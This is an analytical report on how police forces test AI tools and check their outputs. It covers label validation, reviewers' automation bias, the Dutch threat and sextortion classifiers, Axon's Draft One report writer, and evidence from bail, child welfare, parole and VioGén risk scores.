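Reading takes a lot of time, so a force may want to test a model against labels it already has. In this study, Relins and Birks compared the model's labels with the control room's flags for incidents that involved mental ill health, drugs or alcohol.

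The model found no evidence of mental ill health in the text of 121 of the 358 incidents that operators had flagged for it, and found strong evidence in 220 incidents without a flag. The reviewer had upheld all 57 strong mental health labels in the sample, but if the flags were correct, the model's precision for mental ill health would be only 27%, because all 220 unflagged incidents would count as false alarms.

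The researchers then read some of these logs, though not systematically. Many of the flagged incidents without evidence were prank calls, dropped calls or traffic incidents. The logs of the unflagged incidents included named mental health conditions and references to self-harm. The operators may have known things that weren't in the log, for example from earlier calls about the same address. Removing uncommon words could also have deleted some evidence, such as the name of a medicine. But police staff told the researchers that operators under pressure apply the flags inconsistently, and that a flag rarely changes the immediate response. The researchers decided not to use the flags as ground truth.

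West Yorkshire Police tested their Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool on a much larger set of existing records. The tool forecasts whether a domestic abuse incident will be followed within a year by no further incident, a less serious one or a more serious one. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025), the force and its research partner trained the tool on a quarter of a million past cases and tested it on another quarter of a million. With so many cases, chance hardly affects the results. But the test can only use abuse that the police recorded. If a victim suffers further violence and doesn't report it, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. The force had already found that its records understated coercive control, and applied the algorithm to updated data to address this.

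West Yorkshire planned a shadow pilot but replaced it with a trial in which officers would use the tool. Such a trial shows how officers respond to the scores but makes the scores harder to assess. If officers protect a victim because the tool predicted serious harm, and no harm follows, the prediction looks wrong. The ICO advised the force to record when officers disagree with the tool, so that it could evaluate both the officers and the tool.

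### Reviewers who see the model's label

The person who reviewed the 250 segments saw the model's label before deciding whether to change it. Survey researchers call this dependent verification. In a blind review, the reviewer labels the text without seeing the model's label, and someone then compares the two. Either method will probably catch an absurd label. But on a borderline log, a reviewer who sees the model's "uncertain" may find it reasonable enough, even if they would have chosen "no evidence" on their own.

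Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 online workers. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community discussions by theme without help, and other groups of five labelled the same excerpts while seeing a language model's suggestions. People who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels shifted strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels as ground truth, the same model's measured performance rose significantly.

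Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports a more optimistic result. Students who received suggestions corrected many of them and did not become more accepting over time. One group accepted 73% at first and 72% later. This suggests that their trust didn't grow during the task, but they may have leaned towards the suggestions from the start.

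The design of the review form can also affect how many errors people report. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they marked. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. A force could let reviewers reject a label with one click, and could choose reviewers who aren't all enthusiastic about the tool.

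These participants were not police staff, and a reviewer asked to audit a model may look harder for mistakes than someone paid to label text. Still, showing reviewers the model's label probably leads them to find too few errors. The finding that the model overstated substance misuse is therefore fairly safe, since the reviewer rejected so many labels despite seeing them first. The perfect score on 171 homelessness labels is less reliable. A force that can't run a fully blind review could have someone label 50 of the texts without seeing the model's labels, then check whether disagreement with the model is more common on those texts than on the rest.

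### The College of Policing's guidance

In June 2025 the College of Policing published *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, which includes advice for police project leads on testing AI tools. It introduces no new obligations, but the part on testing, *Validation and verification* (2025), repeats a requirement from the College's official professional practice that forces should test every machine learning tool on their own data, however much it has been tested elsewhere. Abbreviations, recording habits and the mix of incidents differ between forces, so a tool's errors may differ too.

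The data should also be new to the model. Relins and Birks tested their model on logs from the force in question, but they had refined some of the prompts after seeing the model's mistakes on the same collection of logs. The measured error rates may therefore be a little lower than they would be on logs from another month. In the Boston study, Relins and colleagues avoided this problem by developing the prompts on separate reports.

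For tools that classify or predict, the College of Policing tells forces to use precision and recall instead of accuracy, and to weigh false positives and false negatives by the harm each causes. It also recommends a bias audit, in which analysts run the tool separately on data about groups for whom it may perform poorly. For example, a model trained on domestic abuse cases might work badly for male victims or female perpetrators.

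Tools that write text need a different kind of test, because a summary can be good in several ways. The College of Policing suggests giving the same interview transcript to the tool and to an employee who regularly writes witness statements, then presenting both versions in random order to an expert. This form of blind review compares the tool's output with the work it would replace, so a force can approve a tool that makes mistakes if staff make as many. The College also recommends running the tool several times on the same text to check that its output is consistent, and having people review the results even when automated scores are available.

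Participants in a November 2025 workshop on police language models gave a good reason for that last recommendation. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how officers, officials, companies and academics tried out tools for transcription, translation and summaries there. Transcripts are commonly scored by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. A tool that drops 50 "ums" from a 1,000-word interview has an error rate of 5% but loses little, while one that drops only the "not" from "I did not hit her" has an error rate of 0.1% and turns a denial into a confession. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that serious errors count for more and that prosecutors and defence lawyers help to identify them. They also want evaluators from outside the police, partly because some participants worried that staff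 might sabotage a tool to protect their jobs.

Like the ICO, the College of Policing wants a test plan with clear success criteria. Relins and Birks began with four grades of evidence and reduced them to three when the model couldn't reliably separate weak from moderate evidence. That was reasonable in research meant to find out what the model could do, but a force that did the same shortly before a launch would be changing the test to suit the tool.

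Once the tests are complete, the force's ethics body examines the results, and the chief constable and the head of information security must approve the launch. The College of Policing also tells forces to lock the model before they try it in real operations, because test results apply only to the version that staff tested. For the same reason, the force should check the tool again after any upgrade.

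### Many cases and one case

A well-designed review can support a sound estimate of how many incidents involve substance misuse, even though the model is often wrong about individual ones. According to the correction, about 222 of the 292 uncertain incidents contain no relevant evidence, but the method can't identify which ones. The total is enough for estimating demand for drug services, but an officer about to visit one of the addresses needs to know whether that incident is among the 222.

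For this reason, Relins and Birks conclude that nobody should trust the individual labels, and they argue against using them to prioritise cases. Their results seem to justify this for substance misuse, where the reviewer upheld fewer than half of the strong labels. The conclusion may be too sweeping for mental ill health, because the reviewer upheld all 57 strong labels. If those were a random sample, the error rate would probably be below about 5%, and the labels might be accurate enough to use when deciding which logs a specialist reads first.

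It would not be good enough to send officers to a house expecting someone in a mental health crisis, because that house could be among the 5%. Officers can reduce that risk by reading the log before they go. Half of the logs in the study were 181 words or fewer, which takes about a minute to read.

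## How do staff check a model's outputs in daily work?

Once a model is in use, a reviewer must usually decide how to handle one case at a time. The mistakes they can catch depend partly on what the tool shows them. Three tools work in very different ways: Threat To Life, a Dutch model that scores intercepted messages; the Dutch sextortion classifier; and Draft One, an American product that writes police reports from body-camera audio.

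| Tool | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat To Life | Messages with a score from 0 to 1 | Reads the likeliest threats and decides whether to act | Threats with low scores, which nobody reaches |
| Sextortion classifier | A list of record numbers | Opens each report and decides whether it concerns sextortion | Cases that are not on the list |
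| Draft One | A written account with some gaps | Edits the text and signs it | Plausible mistakes and missing observations |

### Reading from the top of a pile

In April 2020, French investigators began collecting messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that organised crime groups used, and shared them with the Dutch police. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* reports at least 25 million messages. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 69,000 hours to read them all. Some of the messages concerned murders that the senders were still planning.

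The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, had a model ready by then, adapted from software for recognising talk about drugs. The institute listed signal words that might point to violence, such as "dead", "sleep" and "disappear". Police officers labelled the messages it found as threatening or non-threatening, and the institute trained the model on tens of thousands of sentences containing the words.

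According to Algorithm Register's *Threat To Life model*, specialist police teams use the model like a search engine. The model scores each message, and people decide whether to raise the alarm or intervene. Staff who start with the highest-scoring messages must still judge whether a message saying someone will "sleep tonight" means that person is in danger or is meant literally.

Staff can read a ranked pile of reports without a fixed threshold, but the point where they stop reading becomes one in practice. In the imagined sextortion example, the 1,690 highest-scoring reports include 700 relevant ones, or 41%. The next 4,160 include only 200, about one in 21. A reader who has just opened twenty irrelevant reports in a row could reasonably conclude that the rest are not worth reading, although they may still include 300 relevant reports. In a live investigation, new messages with high scores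 also keep arriving, so a message with a middling score may never reach the top of the pile.

According to the register, the model has blind spots and can miss threats. The signal words may be one cause, because a model trained on examples chosen by keyword can miss threats phrased in other ways. The police say they improve the model with feedback and new training data, but readers who start with the highest-scoring messages will mostly give feedback on those.

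Computer Weekly reports that the Dutch police had alerted 22 people to possible gang violence by July 2020. The team also searched for keywords, so this figure doesn't show how many the model found. The UK's National Crime Agency did not have the Dutch model and relied on keyword searches, analysts and its own software. It reported that it and other police forces had prevented 200 threats to life by the same month. The two totals aren't comparable, because the countries had different numbers of EncroChat users and counted different things. Neither total shows how many threats the model caught that a keyword search would have missed.

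### A list of record numbers

The Dutch sextortion classifier gives staff only a list of record numbers from the police's incident database, with no text or explanation. A vice investigator opens each report, decides whether it concerns sextortion and determines the next step. According to the Algorithm Register, the police chose this design to stop staff from automatically relying on the system's judgement.

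The main strength of the design is that it forces the investigator to read the report. If the tool displayed a sentence such as "he says he will send the pictures", a busy investigator might read only that sentence and miss that the report concerns two friends arguing about holiday photographs. The list doesn't show how high the score was or which words produced it, but investigators still know how the model classified each report, because the list contains only the numbers of reports it classified as sextortion.

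The police could also hide whether the model flagged a report by mixing in some that it did not flag. Investigators would have to judge each report without knowing why it was included, and the added reports would help measure how many cases the model misses. However, investigators would have more to read, and most of the extra reading would turn up nothing.

A case can drop out at two points before an investigator sees the list. First, the tool only retrieves reports from seven categories, including blackmail, grooming and online sexual harassment, so the model never processes a sextortion report that an officer has filed as fraud. Recall measured only within those categories would be too high, because it would leave out every case filed elsewhere. Second, a report drops out if the model scores it below a threshold. The model combines the votes of many decision trees, which are chains of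 simple questions about the text. According to the register, the police set the threshold at 0.52 "to make the result as good as possible", but the register contains no explanation of how they weighed missed victims against false flags.

The police trained the tool on reports from the Rotterdam region and so far use it only on reports from there, so they would need to test it again before using it nationally.

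Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* describes another Dutch tool, which asks fraud victims for missing details and advises them either to file a report or to try something else, such as a legal help desk. Victims can ignore the advice, and the police process every report they file, so staff still read them all. Wrong advice therefore can't keep a filed report from the police, but it can discourage a victim from filing one, and the police would not see that case.

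### What checking removes and what it loses

Investigators make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 90% of the imagined model's correct flags and reject 95% of its false ones. That leaves 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 248 of the 4,950 false ones. Precision rises from 15.4% to about 77%, which spares many people an unnecessary call from the police.

Recall falls from 90% to 81% because the investigators wrongly reject 90 genuine cases. Recall after review is the model's recall multiplied by the share of correct flags that reviewers confirm, here 0.90 × 0.90. Since that share can't exceed 1, checking flags can't raise recall. Perfect investigators would keep it at 90%, but nobody would review the 100 genuine cases that the model missed. The same calculation applies to any tool whose flags people check, including facial recognition.

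The force now misses 190 victims, but those whose reports the investigators rejected are much easier to find. The investigators reject about 4,790 flagged reports, and 90 of these, or one in 53, concern sextortion. Among the reports that the model did not flag, the rate is about one in 940. A second investigator who reads 300 randomly chosen rejected reports can expect to find five or six victims. The same number of unflagged reports would probably contain none.

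A force that only wants to find more victims should therefore start with the rejected flags, but it still needs a sample of unflagged reports to estimate the model's recall.

### Reading time and the threshold

If experienced investigators need three minutes to check a flag instead of five, checking all 5,850 takes about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks for one person. The Dutch police list extra work for vice departments as a drawback of their sextortion tool. A manager who can't spare the time can ask investigators to read faster, which will probably cause more mistakes, or raise the threshold so there is less to read.

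The next table uses the higher threshold from the earlier example, which cuts the model's recall to 70% and its false positive rate to 1%. It assumes investigators are as accurate as before.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to read | 5,850 | 1,690 |
| Reading time at three minutes a flag | 290 hours | 85 hours |
| Cases that the model misses | 100 | 300 |
| Cases that investigators wrongly reject | 90 | 70 |
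| Cases that investigators confirm | 810 | 630 |
| False flags that investigators confirm | 248 | 50 |

The higher threshold saves about 208 hours, but the force finds 180 fewer victims, which is about 70 minutes of reading for each missed victim. Many managers would spend 70 minutes to find a victim if someone put the choice to them that way. They are more likely to see only the hours, because staffing figures include all the time spent on false flags, and the force has no figure for missed victims unless it has sampled the unflagged reports.

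After the change, the total number of missed victims rises from 190 to 370, but the usual quality figures improve. Precision after review rises from 77% to 93%, and investigators will notice that the flags have become more useful. A force that reports precision and reading time to its managers should also report an estimate of recall, even a rough one.

### A draft to edit and sign

Axon, the world's largest producer of body cameras, makes Draft One, which gives the officer a text to correct. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects a recording and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer can also add details by typing or speaking. A language model then writes an account from the recording's transcript.

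An officer can check a draft report better than an investigator can check a stranger's report, because the officer was there. But the draft is based on what people said, and much of what matters in policing happens without anyone describing it. If a driver keeps reaching under the seat and the officer doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will leave it out. Axon advises officers to narrate what they see at the scene and to repeat what people tell them.

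The software has several features meant to make officers read the draft. It leaves marked gaps where the transcript lacks information and blocks submission until the officer has dealt with them. Departments can set it to insert absurd sentences that the officer must remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. They can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

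These features show that an officer has worked on the text, but not that the officer has compared it with the event. An officer can spot the squirrels by skimming. Moving words, deleting them and filling gaps all count towards the required changes, so an officer can meet a 10% minimum without checking any facts. The default settings also block the tool for felonies, the more serious class of crimes in US law, and for incidents that led to an arrest, but departments can switch these restrictions off.

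Police in Warren, Michigan, began a 60-day trial of AI for writing reports in August 2026. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration with a planted error, an alibi involving a time loop. Officers have to write only 10% of each report. A reporter suggested that AI did most of the writing and the officer then reviewed it. The police commissioner called that "a fair statement" but added that officers have to attest that the text represents their own perspective.

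### Time saved and time spent checking

Departments have reported that Axon's Draft One saves officers a lot of time. Axon has advertised that officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, spent 82% less time on reports, but that figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. KQED reports that the same department found reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, or 65% less time. Officers in Campbell, California, said the tool saved them about 50 hours in the first month. These figures can mislead if officers use the tool mainly for simple incidents, which take less time to write up anyway.

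Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *No Man's Hand* by running a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission. The officers with Draft One were not significantly faster, and a comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

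The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes a report, with a 95% confidence interval from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The interval is probably so wide because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. A further analysis that excluded the longest 5% of reports is more informative. In that analysis, officers without the tool took 47 minutes on average, and those with it took about three minutes longer. The confidence interval runs from roughly four minutes saved to ten minutes lost, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 82%, or 39 minutes.

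One reason is that the written account is only part of a police report. Officers also have to enter details of every witness and every piece of property, and many already use templates for common incidents. Checking the draft also takes time. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, the Manchester officers spent significant time removing irrelevant material, correcting inaccuracies and adding important facts the draft had missed.

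Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided against keeping Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes their deputy chief as saying they did not see the significant time savings they had hoped for, because reviewing the drafts took up some of the time saved by generating them.

A lack of time savings may be a good sign for oversight, since it suggests that officers were checking the drafts. But if a department adopts the tool to save time and officers spend that time on corrections, supervisors may press them to hurry. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that opposes AI-drafted reports, calls this a trap for officers because the department wants speed but blames the officer if an unchecked error gets through.

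### Which errors do officers and supervisors catch?

The Manchester trial measured only time, so it doesn't show how many errors officers corrected or overlooked. In one well-known case, an officer did catch an error. Sims's *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* describes a draft report in Heber City, Utah, which claimed that an officer had turned into a frog, after the body camera recorded the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. That error was easy to spot. A remark attributed to the wrong brother would be much harder to catch, especially at the end of a shift.

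A supervisor normally reads the report next. In a later experiment on what supervisors notice, Adams showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced reviewers, who didn't know which ones involved AI. The reviewers could identify those reports no better than by guessing, and they approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI was involved.

The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The ACLU quotes Adams's estimate that the difference would move a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. This is some evidence of a problem, but it isn't very strong, because only 20 of the 80 reports involved AI, the overall quality ratings showed no reliable difference, and the accuracy result (p = 0.038) was one of several comparisons. The reviewers also had not been at the scene, so they could only rate how accurate a report seemed.

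It is more troubling that the reviewers rated AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them just as often as other reports. Lower completeness is expected from a tool that works from a transcript. A supervisor can notice that a report lacks detail without knowing what is missing. Usually only the officer can supply those details, and the recording is the only independent check on the officer's memory.

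### Keeping the first draft

A department has to compare the draft with the finished report to find out what officers correct, and for a long time departments using Axon's Draft One could not. EFF found in 2025 that the software did not save the first draft or any later version, so only the officer could say, from memory, which words came from the software. Axon defended this in a statement to Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*), arguing that Draft One followed the normal police practice of keeping only the final report.

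That comparison is incomplete because a discarded Draft One text, unlike a discarded draft the officer wrote, is the output the officer was supposed to check. Without it, nobody can tell how many errors the officer corrected, if any.

Axon's guide describes an option, planned for December 2025, that lets US departments keep the first draft, partly because new legislation requires some of them to. The option is off by default. It saves the model's original text, without the planted errors, but not the versions between that text and the submitted report. A department can compare the two to see what changed.

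The comparison would immediately reveal some failures of review, such as an officer who regularly changes exactly the required 10%. It would be less useful when an officer barely changed a report, because the draft may have been good or the officer may not have read it closely. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warned about careless reading at a conference in October 2026. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, he expects officers to check their first few drafts carefully and then relax after dozens that seem accurate. A department could test for this by taking a random sample of reports, including some from officers who have used the tool for months, and having someone watch the recordings and count the errors that remain in the signed versions.

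## Do human reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

A reviewer shows automation bias when they accept a model's output despite evidence that should have led them to reject it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. A reviewer may act on a wrong output, such as a flag on a report about holiday photographs, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The earlier research reviewed in the paper suggests that people rely too much on a system when they are short of time or the task is complex, and are more careful when they have to answer to others for a decision.

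Reviewers may also follow a model only when its output matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. These reviewers will reject some of the model's mistakes, but they will also reject correct outputs that surprise them and accept mistakes they would have made themselves. Many police models learn from officers' labels, so a model and its reviewers are likely to share some mistakes.

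### Experiments with police officers

*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how Dutch officers respond to advice that fits or contradicts their own judgement. Local departments sent an online survey to about 400 street-level officers, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, a mock system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing offender, and the officer chose where to go.

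The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would expect. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to leave by motorway in a fast car. The researchers then randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it gave a short reason. The officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, with these average results:

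| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected place | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendation 0.38 points more than the unexpected one (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval for that estimate runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so the experiment can't rule out that explanations affect trust about as much as whether the recommendation was expected.

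Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following it by about 1.28, so a difference of 0.38 points would raise the odds by only about 10%. Officers may also follow advice they expected because they would have gone to the recommended place anyway. The researchers excluded a group that received no advice from their analysis, so the results don't show how many officers changed their minds.

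Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't blindly trust AI but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. The effect looks milder in the averages, since officers gave even the unexpected recommendations nearly 5 out of 7. Neither place was defined as the correct answer, so the experiment also can't show whether officers notice errors, or whether those who went against the system were right to.

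In *Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?*, Lee (2025) tested whether police officers change their minds after seeing an algorithm's prediction. US officers read profiles of young offenders and estimated the probability that each would be rearrested within three years. They then saw the algorithm's prediction and estimated again. According to Lee's longer paper, *Racial Implications of Police-Algorithm Interactions* (2025), one group saw each offender's race, another did not, and a third saw it for only some of the profiles.

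When officers could see race, their first estimates were higher for Black offenders than for White offenders with otherwise the same characteristics. After seeing the algorithm's prediction, these officers tended to move their estimates towards it. But only Black officers lowered their estimates significantly, and White officers did not significantly change theirs.

The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will correct officers' biases, because a model can't correct an officer who doesn't respond to it. But a statistically significant change in one group and no significant change in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially if one is much larger. Also, moving an estimate towards the algorithm's improves it only if the algorithm's is closer to the truth, and rearrest is a flawed measure of the truth because it depends partly on whom the police choose to stop.

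### Experiments where the answer is known

Some experiments with members of the public can measure error more clearly because the researchers know what happened in each case. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and whether borrowers would repay loans. For the court cases, they built a risk score from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released.

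Almost every way of presenting the score helped participants predict better than they did without it. However, they could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways.

Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people were less likely to adjust a recommendation when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong. In their 2021 experiment, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and some of them could adjust it. Those students made smaller adjustments to the worst recommendations, and on the whole their changes made the predictions less accurate.

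The students probably failed because they had almost nothing to check the recommendation against. A short profile can't show that someone did unusually badly on the day. An investigator who opens a flagged report can check it much more easily, because the text usually shows whether it concerns sextortion. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar distinction between diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the right answer, and predictions about what someone will do. The results from Green and Chen's workers and the ETH students are therefore a better guide to police tools that predict violence or reoffending than to tools that sort reports. Both groups also had no training for the work and little at stake.

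### Professionals who override real scores

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, trained bail judges deciding real cases see a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain, which they often override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether these overrides reduced misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

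The researchers compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. They kept the share equal because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see very little misconduct. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, and they used the differences between judges to do this. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would have detained.

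The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score would have done alone, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the score also narrowed the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the weaker judges widened it.

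The better and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the score lacked. The weaker judges reacted more to dramatic events, becoming more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

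These findings probably also apply to police tools that predict behaviour, such as West Yorkshire's domestic abuse tool. But police officers usually have more goals than a bail judge, who in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct. An officer who departs from a risk score to respect a victim's wishes may have made a good decision even if the score was the more accurate prediction.

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. When someone calls a hotline about a child, staff decide whether to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk. If the estimated risk that the child will have to leave home is high enough, the system marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it. For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong information, so staff saw some incorrect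 scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited families in this range, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were not disagreeing with the scores at random.

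"Wrong" here means different from the score the model should have produced, which is itself only a prediction. Some of the 57% may have needed an investigation because of factors the model didn't include. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a model's mistakes in real work.

The researchers think it helped that staff could still see the original records. The fault affected the model's inputs, but the correct history was still in the database. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it's unclear whether people trained after its introduction would do as well. A police officer who sees only a risk score, or who has never assessed a case without one, may be much less likely to notice a similar fault.

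Parole officers in Georgia receive a risk score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision, which they can raise or lower. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 cases with scores close to the points where the recommendation changes. Powell works for the agency that employs the officers. The officers raised the level in 1,254 cases and lowered it in 941, an override rate of 26%. The researchers found that raising the level reduced rearrests, while lowering it had no significant effect.

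They see this as a sign that officers notice things the algorithm doesn't. But closer supervision might reduce rearrests no matter who receives it. Showing that officers chose the right people would require comparing their choices with the same number of increases assigned at random. The cases where officers lowered the supervision level are more encouraging, because they saved work without a detectable rise in rearrests, although a small rise would be hard to detect in 941 cases.

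The officers' choices also varied by the parolee's race. Black parolees made up 65% of the cases in which officers raised the level and 57% of those in which they followed the recommendation. Parolees whose level officers raised had more past arrests for violence on average, which may explain some of the difference.

### How often do Spanish officers change a risk level?

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a form, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", which determines her protection. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) reports over 7.1 million assessments since 2007. According to Martínez Garay's *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), completed in 2022, the version then in use applied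 a formula to the answers and was not a machine learning system. But officers had much the same task as they would with a machine learning score.

Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers leave VioGén's risk level unchanged 95% of the time. It cites the figure when discussing Spain's rules for fully automated decisions, which implies that officers add little. The figure comes from a work published in 2014, before the police introduced new forms in 2019 and a new system, VioGén-2, in June 2025. No figure for the years since seems to be public.

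Martínez Garay reports that officers could only raise VioGén's risk level, never lower it. That makes it much less surprising that they left the level unchanged in 95% of cases, which might otherwise look like rubber-stamping. The report uses a sample of 407 cases from a study published in 2016. VioGén rated 211 of them as no risk and the other 196 as at least low risk. Over the next three months, police received new complaints of abuse in 3 of the 211 cases and 17 of the 196.

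If officers had known exactly which women would report new abuse, they would have needed to raise the level for three women whom the system had judged to be at no risk, less than 1% of the 407 cases. They might also have moved some of the 17 it had rated low to medium, but raising all 20 would still have changed only 5% of the levels. The system had also assigned some risk to 179 women who made no new complaint, and officers had no power to correct those assessments.

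However, the sample can't show whether officers are attentive, because police protection may have prevented some attacks and some women may have been attacked again without reporting it. In either case, the right number of changes would be different.

Officers also influence the result before the system calculates it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires judgement, such as whether a man is excessively jealous or whether sex was forced. An officer who thinks the result is too low might go back and change a doubtful answer, which wouldn't count as an override. Since 2019, the form has automatically raised some low results when a separate scale indicates a high risk of homicide, so it may already make some of the changes that officers used to make. A new override rate would be useful, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to judge the officers.

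### Measuring the reviewer

A low override rate may mean that the model is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. A high rate is just as hard to interpret, as the example of the bail judges shows. A more useful test is whether overrides are right more often than the outputs they replace.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 reports and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers each override 50 outputs, one after reading carefully and the other by picking reports at random.

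| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct outputs made wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left at the end | 70 | 140 |

The careful reviewer and the random one both have an override rate of 5%, but the careful reviewer removes 30 errors overall and the random one adds 40. When there are only two possible answers, either the override or the output it replaces is right, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are correct.

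That test can still mislead when most flags are false. The imagined sextortion model produces 5,850 flags, of which 4,950 are wrong. An investigator who rejected every flag without reading it would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 900 victims the model had found.

A force can avoid this problem by comparing the rate at which reviewers override the model's wrong outputs with the rate at which they override its correct ones. The investigators in the earlier example reject 95% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones, while the lazy investigator rejects 100% of both. Anyone who overrides without looking will have roughly equal rates, so a large gap between the two is evidence that a reviewer can tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

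To calculate these rates, someone has to establish the right answer for each output in a sample that includes outputs the reviewer accepted. Experienced colleagues can do this for a report about sextortion by rereading the text without seeing the earlier decisions. To check a prediction of violence, the force has to wait to see whether violence occurs, and its own response may change the outcome.

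### Recording a judgement first

Police forces can reduce automation bias by having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the model's output. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments like that of Schroeder and colleagues, in which people shifted their labels towards the model's suggestions. A reviewer who decides first can't be influenced in this way, and the force gets a record of when the reviewer and the model disagree.

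Reviewers who answer before seeing the model's prediction may become attached to their first answer. In Lee's experiment, officers gave their own estimates first, and the White officers did not significantly change theirs after seeing the algorithm's prediction, even though doing so could have helped correct a racial gap. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the prediction from the start, so it can't show whether deciding first made officers more stubborn. A force that uses this method could send disagreements to another person instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider alone.

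The method also takes time, and it doesn't work if the reviewer already knows what the model decided, as when reviewers work from the Dutch sextortion tool's list of flagged reports. A force could use it only for a sample of cases, or for decisions that would seriously affect someone.

### Planting known errors

A supervisor can insert outputs that are known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally showed staff wrong scores about real children, so researchers could study how staff responded to errors that would have been unethical to introduce deliberately. Police forces face the same ethical problem, so they should use invented or closed cases, or make sure that someone removes the planted error before anyone acts on it.

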